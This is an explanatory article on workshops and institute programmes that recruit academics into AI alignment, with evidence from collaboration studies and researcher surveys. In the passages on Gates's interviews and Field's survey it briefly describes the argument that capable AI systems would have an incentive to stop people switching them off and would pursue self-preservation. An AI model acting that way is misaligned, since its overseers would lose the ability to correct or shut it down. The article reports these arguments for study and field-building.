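# Workshops and theory-institute programs that introduce academics to AI alignment

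## Why alignment researchers hold meetings for other fields

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people checking them. Few people worked on it in the early 2010s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley and one of the first organisations in the field, had five full-time staff at the end of 2013, only one of them a researcher. Since late 2012, MIRI and a growing number of other organisers have held meetings to draw mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and other academics into the work. The meetings range from a weekend workshop to a semester at a research institute. Organisers usually know who came but know much less about what the visitors did next, and most of the evidence on that comes from the organisers or their funders.

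Some researchers define alignment more narrowly. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar, Saparov and colleagues call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human intends, and for simplicity they take that human to be the developer. Such a system can still make mistakes because it lacks ability.

The difficulty starts with requests, which rarely contain everything the person wants. The *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that began work in 2014, includes a project on program synthesisers, which write a program from a short description of what the user wants. A synthesiser asked for a "word that starts with the letter a" may return just "a", which satisfies the request but isn't what the user wanted. A person spots this mistake at once, but the same kind of gap could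 go unnoticed in ten thousand lines of code, which is why the definition includes systems more capable than their checkers.

### The case for recruiting established academics

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, counted 35 researchers at that year's five workshops. Three were assistant professors or above. Nearly all were under 30 and had published little, and Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people, who would know the related results and formal tools, have better research tactics and be able to write for peer review. He had some reason to think such people could contribute quickly, because he could find earlier academic work near every open problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and its one researcher, had described. Since the 1960s, game theorists had been asking under what conditions rational players would cooperate with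 players like themselves, and social choice theorists had a vast literature on combining conflicting values by voting.

Philosophers and lawyers also belong in the discussion. In *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, Perry (2017) complained that it had so far involved mainly technical AI researchers. He pointed out that solving every technical problem would still leave open whose values a system should follow and who gets to decide.

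Recruiting a professor can also bring in students. Anwar and colleagues wrote their agenda as a call to researchers in machine learning and neighbouring fields, and made each of its 200-odd questions roughly the size of a dissertation. A professor can put several students on such questions and keep doing so for decades, but the students need funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that added money to FLI's 2015 program, reviewed the projects after eighteen months and was surprised by how cheap many of them were. Their budgets averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

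The support of established academics can also influence other funders. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015 after a long list of AI researchers had signed its open letter on keeping AI beneficial. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued for wording close to FLI's in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. The foundation's program director had contacted him partly because of the letter. In its review, Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over such calls than it had thought. It also suspected a link to an explainable AI program at DARPA, the US military's research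 agency, but had no specific evidence for one.

### The case against

Senior researchers rarely change subject. A professor has spent decades building a reputation, collaborations and grants in one area, much of which doesn't transfer, and organisers can offer only a weekend in return. The evidence from these early meetings is indirect but also suggests that senior researchers are hard to recruit. Muehlhauser reported that the most common complaint he heard from the top researchers MIRI wanted was that its work was not formal enough, or was too unclear to follow without more effort than they cared to make. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), staff at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed Open Philanthropy, noted that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds of FLI's competition. They suspected that long application forms and pressure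 to keep budgets small had made applying not worth the effort. If so, a bigger budget might have kept those applicants in.

Researchers who do say yes may relabel their existing work as alignment research. After eighteen months of FLI's grants, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more concerned about proposals that "nominally address" safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. Muehlhauser had earlier argued that mathematicians solving a problem for a journal pick different pieces of it than someone who wants the answer for AI would, and can work all day very near the right question without producing anything useful.

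The reviewer's judgement of what is useful deserves some suspicion, because the review defines the field for most purposes as whatever Yudkowsky thinks it is. The review also makes the opposite argument, that researchers can do much of the work without any interest in AI, as long as they find the problem interesting as mathematics or philosophy. Both can be true, depending on how exactly organisers can state the problem. If any correct solution would help, the solver's motives hardly matter. If the problem is vaguer, a guest who doesn't care about the application will drift away from it, and outsiders will find it hard to tell when existing work has just been relabelled as alignment research.

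### The formats

Organisers have tried five main formats. A two-day workshop brings invited researchers together for talks and conversation, as one did in San Francisco in February 2023. A semester program takes place at a theory institute, a research centre that hosts visiting scholars. It opens with a boot camp, a week of lectures that gives participants a common background. Mathematicians had long used such openings to reach outsiders. For example, MSRI, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, aims its introductory workshops at researchers outside the program. A single-theory summit gathers people around one body of mathematics that may bear on alignment. An open conference takes applications from anyone interested and may run as an unconference, where attendees propose and lead the sessions. A conference tied to a fund lets newcomers apply for funding after the talks, a pattern that FLI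 set in 2015 and the UK AI Security Institute's conference later followed.

### The first meetings, 2012 to 2017

MIRI's workshop series began in November 2012, when Yudkowsky and three others spent a week in Berkeley on a problem in mathematical logic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent proof system above a certain strength can prove its own consistency. An AI that acts only on what it can prove therefore has trouble proving that a successor that reasons the same way will act safely, since an inconsistent system could "prove" any action safe. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem. During the week, the group found the core result of a paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", and MIRI decided to hold more workshops.

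Five workshops followed in 2013. The April one lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five stayed throughout. The others lasted a week each, and one was in Oxford. All opened with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems. Fifteen of the year's 35 researchers had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. Muehlhauser wanted to use the workshops to find people MIRI could hire, expose more researchers to its agenda and make progress on the problems. He expected to hire two participants in early 2014, and the December workshop alone led to seven technical reports. Exposing researchers to the agenda had led to less independent work than he had hoped.

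MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 meetings up to July 2018. Six of them, in the summer of 2015, were three-day introductions for people from different backgrounds, each on a single topic such as decision theory. MIRI also reimbursed mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who ran their own workshops under the name MIRIx, which could be as simple as some friends reading MIRI's papers together over snacks. MIRI said it wanted more people thinking about alignment problems, more people to invite to its main workshops, and more candidates to hire. It had discontinued MIRIx by 2024.

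The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought senior people from the start. Its first conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts attendance at 79. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included Russell, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the main international AI conference. Sessions covered economics, law, prospects for human-level AI, and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly outstrip people. FLI barred the press, forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission, and set aside more than two hours each full afternoon for breakout groups on the beach.

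FLI credits the conference with the open letter, a document of research priorities, and Musk's donation. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that had supported the meeting, announced the donation on 15 January, ten days after the participants went home. Musk, who had spoken at the conference, gave the researchers' agreement as his reason for donating.

Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, and FLI named 37 winning teams on 1 July 2015. FLI's figures for the total awarded vary. Kumar gives about $7 million, the annual report gives $7.1 million, and the later page on the program gives $6.5 million, while the individual grants in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. The money came from Musk, who contributed $6 million to this round, and Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000. Nick Bostrom at Oxford received the largest award, $1.5 million for a research centre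 on AI strategy, and Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727.

Thirteen of the 37 principal investigators on FLI's grant list had attended its San Juan conference, according to the names under the conference photograph. They included Russell, Rossi and Bart Selman, who had all sat on the organising committee. The meeting very likely led to the fund, but FLI found most of the recipients through its open competition.

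It is unclear how many of those recipients were new to the subject. In its review, Open Philanthropy picked out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more that it might have funded itself and that seemed unlikely to have happened without the grants. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, which already took AI risk seriously, and these recipients would probably have done similar work without the money. Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and held these views with low confidence. It had also paid for part of the program, and FLI staff read the review before publication.

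FLI's workshop on the ethics of value alignment, in Long Beach, California, on 9 and 10 December 2017, was much smaller, with a dinner on the Saturday and a single working day. Perry wanted computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and lawyers in one conversation. The first session covered near-term systems such as autonomous vehicles, the second superintelligence, and the third whose values should count. Each opened with very short talks, followed by moderated discussion. Philosophers such as Thomas Metzinger and Joshua Cohen spoke alongside Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a technical researcher. Perry also promised a collection of research problems that need several disciplines. The workshop was meant to widen the conversation, but it drew fairly heavily on people already in it, as seven of the 16 speakers, including two FLI organisers, had been in Puerto Rico.

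### What counts as a lasting collaboration

In judging these meetings, a lasting collaboration means a joint paper, grant, post or organisation that links a newcomer with alignment researchers and is still active a year or more after the meeting. Attendance figures cannot measure this, because they are final on the last day and count veterans along with newcomers. Satisfaction scores don't measure it either. First-time visitors to MIRI's 2013 workshops gave a median of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how happy they were to have come, but in the same year Muehlhauser found that too little independent work was coming out of the workshops. Output counts can also mislead. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from its grants, but the workshop count includes those in which a grantee merely took part.

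MIRI's participant lists give names and affiliations over several years, which allows a rough check. Nate Soares came from Google in December 2013 and was running MIRI by August 2015. Patrick LaVictoire, Scott Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor are listed first with university affiliations and later with MIRI. These cases easily meet the test, but most involved people early in their careers, and Muehlhauser had said MIRI lacked a different kind of recruit.

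Among those who stayed outside MIRI, Ramana Kumar of Cambridge is the clearest case of a workshop leading to later work. He attended the Oxford workshop of November 2013, won $36,750 from FLI in 2015 to build software for the kind of self-referential reasoning studied there, and returned in April 2016 for a MIRI workshop on self-reference and formal verification. The workshop's influence is less clear for Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. He attended the same Oxford workshop and won $196,650 from FLI for a project whose abstract cites the Löbian difficulty as a reason to try something other than proofs. But he was already interested in the area, since Muehlhauser's review lists a 2012 paper by Steunebrink and Jürgen Schmidhuber on self-improving systems among the earlier work, and he might well have applied for the grant without the workshop.

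The lists are least informative about the senior visitors. John Baez, a mathematician at UC Riverside, is named once, in December 2013, which is equally consistent with a single week's visit and with years of correspondence.

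## What studies of scientific meetings say about lasting collaboration

MIRI's participant lists show that Ramana Kumar attended a workshop and later did related work, but not what he would have done otherwise. A survey doesn't settle this either, because attendees can only guess what they would have done. Researchers who study science have found ways around this problem for other kinds of meeting, by randomly assigning who meets whom and by comparing people whose conference took place with people whose conference was cancelled because of a hurricane. None of these studies concerns alignment, and two of the most careful measure grant applications rather than research.

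### A lottery for rooms

The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial at Harvard Medical School, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017). The trial took place within a competition for $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Such projects need people who understand scanners and people who understand diseases. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia in early 2012.

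After a half-hour introduction, the 402 participants went to rooms the researchers had assigned by lottery, four rooms a night with 28 to 43 people in each. For 45 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked round, and then they swapped. Everybody mingled during a short break and later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. So the people in different rooms differed only in whom they had met during those 90 minutes.

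Applications were due about five weeks later. Of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied together, compared with 33 (0.16%) of the 19,962 pairs who had come on the same night but sat in different rooms. That is an increase of about 75%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 112%. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that about 11 of the 19 pairs would have applied together anyway, so sharing a room led roughly eight more pairs to apply together.

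This trial isolates the effect of chance contact when money is at stake and the outcome is measured in weeks. The effect was about a third the size of the advantage from working in the same hospital, and about 1% of the advantage from having written a paper together before. Most applicants found their partners elsewhere: 148 of the 224 applications included only one person from the symposia. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no higher than the others.

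### What a 75% increase means for 100 people

A meeting of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). If each pair had the same chance as Harvard's separate-room pairs, about eight would apply for a grant together. At the same-room rate, about 14 would. The 75% increase therefore comes to about six extra pairs, with a confidence interval of zero to nine, and 99.7% of pairs still would not apply together.

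Even six is generous for an alignment meeting, because it includes pairs that don't serve the meeting's purpose, such as two veterans, or two newcomers whose shared interest is something else. If 30 of the 100 attendees already work on alignment, 2,100 pairs link a newcomer with a veteran. At Harvard's rates, those pairs would submit three or four joint applications without the meeting and about six with it. If the pairs behave independently, a meeting with no effect would still be followed by six or more joint applications about one time in seven. So an organiser who counts six new collaborations after a single meeting, and has nothing to compare them with, can't tell whether it worked.

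Visitors from different universities would probably start from a lower baseline rate of collaboration than the Harvard researchers, who all belonged to the same university system, though often to different hospitals, and had a grant deadline coming up. Two or three extra collaborations could still easily justify a weekend if one of them involves a professor who then puts students on the problem. By this calculation, though, most attendees will leave without a collaborator even when the meeting succeeds.

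### A cancelled conference

The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) knew who would have attended. *Lost in the Storm* compares these people's later joint papers with those of participants in the three previous years' meetings. To remove any trend common to the whole discipline, it also tracks a similar conference, the Midwest Political Science Association's, which took place as planned in all four years. The data cover 17,467 academics and about 86 million pairs.

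Campos and colleagues looked for working papers that appeared one to three years after a meeting and for journal articles that appeared later, including more than four years after it. They excluded pairs who had presented a paper together at the conference. On average, 15.6% of participants later wrote a paper with another participant. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%.

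The effect looks very small when measured by pairs. After the 2009 meeting, about six in every 100,000 possible pairs wrote together, and the cancellation prevented 76 collaborations among 8.8 million possible pairs. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reported this as 548 joint papers instead of an expected 624, though Campos and colleagues counted pairs of people, not papers. The loss per person is a better guide to the effect of a smaller meeting. Two or three in every 100 people missed a co-author they would otherwise have found at the meeting. The rate per pair is misleading because nobody can write with more than a few people, so the chance for any given pair shrinks as a conference grows. Applied to a meeting of 100 people, that rate would predict only a third of a collaboration.

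The study measures the effect of attending an ordinary large conference, with no assigned conversations and no grants. The hurricane also stopped the job interviews that universities hold at the APSA meeting, but the study found no sign that this explained the results. Sharing a panel made no detectable difference, whereas sharing a room at Harvard did. One possible reason is that Harvard's rooms were set up for people to talk to each other, while panellists mostly talk to an audience.

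The political scientists who missed the conference didn't publish noticeably less, and they found about as many new co-authors as before, but elsewhere. When people on the cancelled programme did publish together, their papers came out in journals ranked about five places lower on average. Campos and colleagues think that conferences help people find better-matched partners outside their own circle, so conferences may mainly affect whom researchers work with, not how much they work together. That is a modest benefit for a funder who wants more science, but it is most of what alignment organisers want, since they hope to get people who would have collaborated on something else to collaborate on alignment.

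A meeting can also bring a paper more readers without bringing its author a collaborator. De Leon and McQuillin (2014) used the same cancellation to study 15,624 conference papers in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*. In later work, they found that papers on the cancelled programme became less likely to be cited.

The Gordon Research Conferences, which date from 1931, are built around discussion. According to the organisation's *About GRC*, participants discuss unpublished work and have free afternoons to talk informally. In *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, Chai and Freeman (2019) compared attendees with a matched group who hadn't attended, and inferred that the conferences increase collaboration. Like the hurricane study, this isolates attendance, but it is weaker evidence of cause. Matching can make the two groups alike in what researchers can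 observe, such as past publications, but it can't rule out that people sign up for a conference because they are already looking for new partners.

### Assigned conversations

Organisers have most control over who talks to whom, and the measured effects of this are much larger. The evidence comes from Scialog, a series of three-day conferences run by Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a non-profit funder. About 50 early-career scientists attend each one, with around ten senior scientists as facilitators. The organisers assign everyone to small sessions of three or four people and larger ones of eight to ten. At the end, participants form teams and write proposals, and the funder funds five to eight of the proposals.

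In *Dynamics of social interaction* (2022), Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues studied the first conferences of four Scialog series, on topics from astrophysics to energy storage. They had data on how well each pair of participants knew each other beforehand, which sessions they shared and whether they wrote a proposal together. Pairs who collaborated had spent 63% more effective time together than pairs who didn't, a measure that gives less weight to time spent in larger groups. The difference is equivalent to an extra 15 minutes in a group of four, or 45 minutes in a group of 12.

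To separate cause from coincidence, the researchers generated 2,500 alternative schedules for one of the conferences and calculated how much time the eventual collaborators would have spent together under each. The real schedule gave them more time than over 99% of the alternatives. The only exceptions were schedules that kept the same small groups and changed the larger sessions, so the small groups seem to account for most of the effect. Among people who hadn't known each other at all, 15% of pairs who shared a small session later wrote a proposal together, compared with 1.7% of pairs who could have shared one under another schedule but didn't. Sharing a small session made a joint proposal 8.7 times as likely.

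The organisers may have tended to seat people together because their interests fitted, which would explain part of that gap. Three of the six authors also worked for the funder. Still, the effect is so large that it probably wouldn't vanish if the seating were random.

In a meeting of 100 people divided once into groups of four, only 150 pairs share a group. At Scialog's rates, about 22 of those pairs would write a proposal together, against two or three if they had never shared a group. Harvard's rates gave only six extra collaborations from all 4,950 pairs. But everyone at a Scialog conference chooses a team on the last day, with funding available, so many of the people in those 22 pairs would have teamed up with someone anyway, and the small groups largely determine whom they choose.

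Zajdela and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the process, treating the conference like a catalyst in chemistry. In the simplest version, P is the probability that two people will collaborate, I is the intensity of their interaction at a given moment, and M is the greatest possible intensity. S and W are constants that set the speed of strengthening and weakening:

dP/dt = S × (I/M) × (1 − P) − W × P × (1 − I/M)

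The S term raises P while the two people talk, and the W term lowers it when they stop. Without further interaction, P falls to zero, as if they had completely forgotten each other. To avoid this, Zajdela and colleagues gave their preferred model two resting levels, one low and one high. If the interaction is intense enough for long enough, P rises past the threshold between them and settles at the high level after the conversation ends. Otherwise it falls back to the low level. This model outperformed seven simpler ones at all four conferences, though the margin was small at the astrophysics conference.

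If the model is right, many short exchanges in large groups could have no lasting effect, while one proper conversation among four people could have a permanent one. Nobody has tested with these data whether the effect is permanent, because Zajdela and colleagues ended their study when the teams formed at the end of the conference. The outcome they measured was a proposal written within days of meeting. The study doesn't cover whether the teams were still working together a year later, which is the question that matters for alignment.

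Later Scialog research is consistent with this. Zajdela and Landry's *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) examined conversations among whole groups rather than pairs and concluded that these also shape which teams form. Another study compared Scialog with the American Physical Society's March Meetings, which draw about 10,000 people. According to Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences* (2025), the small conferences were much better at starting collaborations, and online meetings did about as well as in-person ones of similar size. Northwestern University's *Study reveals why in person conferences still matter in a virtual world* (2025) adds that people who met in person got to know a larger share of the other attendees.

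Size isn't the only possible explanation for the difference, because Scialog also invites its participants, assigns their conversations and offers them funding, and the March Meeting does none of this in the same way. The effect of funding is the hardest to judge. Funding was on offer at both Harvard and Scialog, where researchers found the largest effects, but none of these studies compared the same meeting with and without it. FLI's 2015 fund is only a loose parallel, because it was open to people who hadn't attended the Puerto Rico conference and didn't require anyone to form a team there.

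### Meeting more than once

Most of these studies deal with a single encounter. Scialog conferences run for several years with returning participants, but Zajdela and colleagues used only the first year of each series to keep repeat attendance from affecting the results.

The best evidence on repeated meetings is *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, a study of scientists who reviewed grant applications together for the US National Institutes of Health. The panels are a useful test because reviewers join them to judge applications, and the timing of their service allows a comparison between pairs who had already met and pairs who hadn't yet. After serving together, scientists cited each other more. The effect lasted up to ten years after they first met and grew with the number of meetings, which suggests that getting to know someone matters beyond learning that they exist.

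The longest follow-up in this research is ten years, but it tracked citations, and citing a paper takes much less commitment than a joint project. A complexity theorist who cites an alignment paper twice in a decade has been influenced by it but has not joined the field.

The evidence on whether repeat visits lead to joint work is a single case history. Michael Rosen, a biophysicist at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, led a research collaboration that met at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, over five summers from 2013 to 2017. UT Southwestern credits the project with at least a dozen journal articles and with helping to define a new area of research. This looks more like lasting collaboration than anything in the controlled studies. But the account is the university's own and has no comparison group, and scientists willing to give up several summers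 were presumably already keen on the subject. The repeat visits may have led to the papers, or good early results may have kept people coming back.

### When the researchers come from different disciplines

Alignment meetings try to connect people with different training, such as a complexity theorist and someone who trains language models. Several of the studies suggest that brief encounters help such pairs least. At Harvard, sharing a room raised the chance of a joint grant application from 0.35% to 0.94% for pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. For other pairs, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The effect was also no larger for pairs of an imaging specialist and a clinician, even though the grants were meant to bring the two together.

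The hurricane study gives uncertain support to the idea that conferences mainly connect people on neighbouring topics. Campos and colleagues estimated that a conference doubles the chance of finding a co-author among people presenting on the same broad theme, and they found no clear effect across themes. But in a stricter sample, limited to people who were certain to attend, the same-theme effect halves and loses statistical significance, while the effect across themes grows and becomes marginally significant. Even the people presenting on different themes were all working in political science or close to it.

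A longer follow-up of the Harvard experiment is more hopeful for alignment. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) tracked 15,817 pairs of the same scientists for six years, using electronic badges to record who had talked to whom at the symposia. It distinguished a scientist's field, meaning their training, from their intellectual interests, meaning the topics they choose to work on. A neurologist and a cancer specialist, for example, have different fields but may both be interested in ageing. Among pairs who shared some interests, those who talked later wrote 1.2 more papers together than those who didn't. Among pairs from the same field, those who talked wrote 0.98 fewer papers together and also cited each other less, which the paper attributes to competition.

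The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Any two Harvard Medical School faculty members have about a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year, so an ordinary pair can't plausibly gain 1.2 extra papers. But the direction makes sense. Two people with nothing in common can't follow each other, while two people with the same training have less to teach each other and may be competing for the same grants, so the promising pairs lie in between. If that holds outside medicine, a theorist and an alignment researcher don't need the same background, but they do need a problem that already interests them both.

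Lane and colleagues also found that common knowledge matters more for collaborations that start soon after a meeting than for those that start later. This would explain why the Harvard grant deadline, five weeks after the symposia, favoured pairs from the same clinical area. It also means that an organiser who counts joint proposals after a couple of months may miss the slower, cross-disciplinary pairs that the meeting was meant to produce. It is hard to say how much longer such pairs would take to form after an alignment workshop, because the scientists in this experiment all worked in one university's hospitals, a shuttle ride apart, while workshop participants may live several time zones from each other.

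## Whom organisers invite and how they present alignment

Small groups and shared tables help only if the right people come. Organisers determine who comes weeks in advance, when they choose the guests and write the email explaining the meeting.

### Choosing the guests

Invitations let organisers approach the exact experts they want, including professors who would never fill in an application form. But organisers tend to invite people they know. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, independent alignment researcher Alex Altair admits to a similar preference when recruiting for his own team. He finds people he already knows much easier to take on, because he has to vet a stranger, who is "literally a random person from the internet". The article argues that such habits have left a small and homogeneous group deciding what the field works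 on. Choosing workshop guests the same way would bring in few new ideas.

Open applications can reach people outside the organisers' guest list, as FLI's 2015 grant competition did, but only insiders may see the call. ILIAD, a conference on the scientific foundations of alignment, took applications for its first meeting in 2024 and posted its call, *Announcing ILIAD*, on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. A complexity theorist who had never visited the site would have had to hear about the conference some other way.

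Junior guests are easier to win over. In *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Ash Jafari found that, in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, those with five years' experience or less rated the risks of advanced AI higher than their seniors did. But a convinced student may still leave research, and has little say over which papers are accepted or who gets funding. Organisers who mainly invite the most sympathetic people will therefore tend to miss the most influential researchers.

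Organisers must also decide how many guests should already work on alignment. Newcomers need enough of these veterans to find someone to start a project with, but if there are too many, the veterans talk to each other and take places that could have gone to newcomers. At a meeting of 100 people with ten veterans, a newcomer who joins three others at random has a 72% chance of finding no veteran among them. The chance falls to 33% with 30 veterans and 12% with 50, but 50 veterans leave only half the places for newcomers. If organisers assign the groups of four, 25 veterans are enough to put one in each.

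### Travel and location

Paying for travel brings in students and others whose grants don't cover the trip. It does less for people who are short of time or doubt the subject. In early 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, offered AI researchers money for interviews of 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom, the first of which appeared in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The emails didn't mention AI safety, but the response rate was still very low and the sample was biased towards friendly people. This suggests that free travel is unlikely to persuade most researchers to give up a weekend for a workshop.

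Jafari also looked at a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Academics who responded were less worried about funding than people in industry, and much more interested in reading lists and ideas for research problems. Only about 30 academics answered, and they were already interested in safety, but professors may well value a good research problem more than paid accommodation.

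Money can also attract people to the label. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joke about why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Holding a meeting next to a large conference removes most of the travel cost, because the guests are already in town. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), Gates thought safety workshops at the major machine learning conferences were a good idea. But organisers get whoever attends that conference, which for machine learning means few philosophers or complexity theorists. Guests can also leave for the main event, and dropping in for an afternoon shows less interest than flying in for a week.

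### How academics reacted in 2022

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is a detailed account of presenting alignment to academics. Marius Hobbhahn, who later became head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, was then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany. He had talked about alignment in 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students. These ranged from short chats to invited talks, and many began at a poster he took to two gatherings of 150 to 200 students.

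When he opened with human extinction, people took him less seriously. They thought he wanted attention, or was using a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to win the argument. He understood this reaction, because he is sceptical of claims that fertiliser or nuclear power plants will end civilisation, as he can't think of a mechanism. It worked better to start with a technical problem, for example that nobody can see why a neural network gives the answer it does, or that a system can fail on data unlike its training data. He also advised sending academics papers, because they tended to ignore blog posts, and explaining, without trying to convert the listener, why some people work on safety.

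When a reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes", Hobbhahn replied that many of the conversations did get to extinction, but only after half an hour of discussion.

Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, although he had spoken to only a handful of professors and some of them were intrigued. He suggested that they were dismissive because their status depended on their current field, they had watched earlier waves of AI hype die, and they had more standing than a student. If the last explanation is right, they might be more receptive to the same argument from another professor.

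Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on. Many preferred to relabel their existing research as safety, which Hobbhahn admitted to having done himself. He had most success when he suggested a topic close to their current work. For example, he would suggest that someone working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, study how to design the rewards. These are one person's impressions, with no comparison group. He found that the conversations got easier over about three years, but couldn't tell whether this was because AI had improved or because he had become more senior and better at explaining.

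In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Gates argued to them that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people switching them off. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who discussed working on it, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those 13 first wanted to learn more or to have a specific research question or some incentive.

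Five or six months later Gates emailed 86 of the 97, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to take some new action in their work. That is five to eight hours of interviewing for each person who did something new, which would be little time if the action was a change of research topic. But the researchers could have counted reading a paper as a new action, and a lasting effect on beliefs could include lasting scepticism. Gates later tried to work out which researchers were likely to become interested, but called the process messy in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* and gave up on publishing the working, so the results are hard to use for choosing guests.

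Gates and Collin Burns then ran a pilot study of introductory materials, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* Twenty-eight authors from machine learning conferences took a five-hour survey built around eight texts and talks, scoring each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. They preferred "More is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard, though Gates and Burns thought both were great. The participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophy and an emphasis on fear.

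The exact ranking is uncertain. Steinhardt's material averaged 5.7 for liking and a talk by Gates averaged 5.4, and one reader calculated that a gap that size would arise by chance about 29% of the time. All the researchers also went through the materials in the same order, with the authors' names visible. Researchers may also like a text without acting on it. Gates judged that eight of the 28 were interested in alignment afterwards and that two or three were actively annoyed, and wanted a better ratio before expanding the project.

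### Surveys since then

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether reading changes people's opinions. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They were asked to rate their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rate the statements again. The texts included Stuart Russell on alignment, a dramatic forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect, though probably not a large one.

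The respondents were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn's experience might suggest. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought those risks overstated. Most (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term worried more, so Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. But the correlation is weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation), and the causation may run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

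*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024 and found that alignment is rarely a researcher's main concern. Asked what one thing worried them most, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, and 10.6% malicious use. Hobbhahn had also found that people worried more about deliberate harm. The figures are low partly because the researchers sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk, alignment and neighbouring categories such as "disempowerment" and "advanced AI" add up to at most 12%, while the various kinds of misuse add up to nearly 25%.

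Researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely than others to mention existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%). Hobbhahn had similarly noticed that people took safety seriously if they expected AI to transform the world soon. Organisers could use a guest's expectations about AI as a rough guide to whether the guest will consider the long-term argument.

The wording of a question matters too. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. In its third survey, half answered 5% or more, though someone can give that answer and still worry more about fake news. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions because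 he thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey's robustness. Whoever is right about the method, the framing put off the kind of senior researcher organisers hope to attract.

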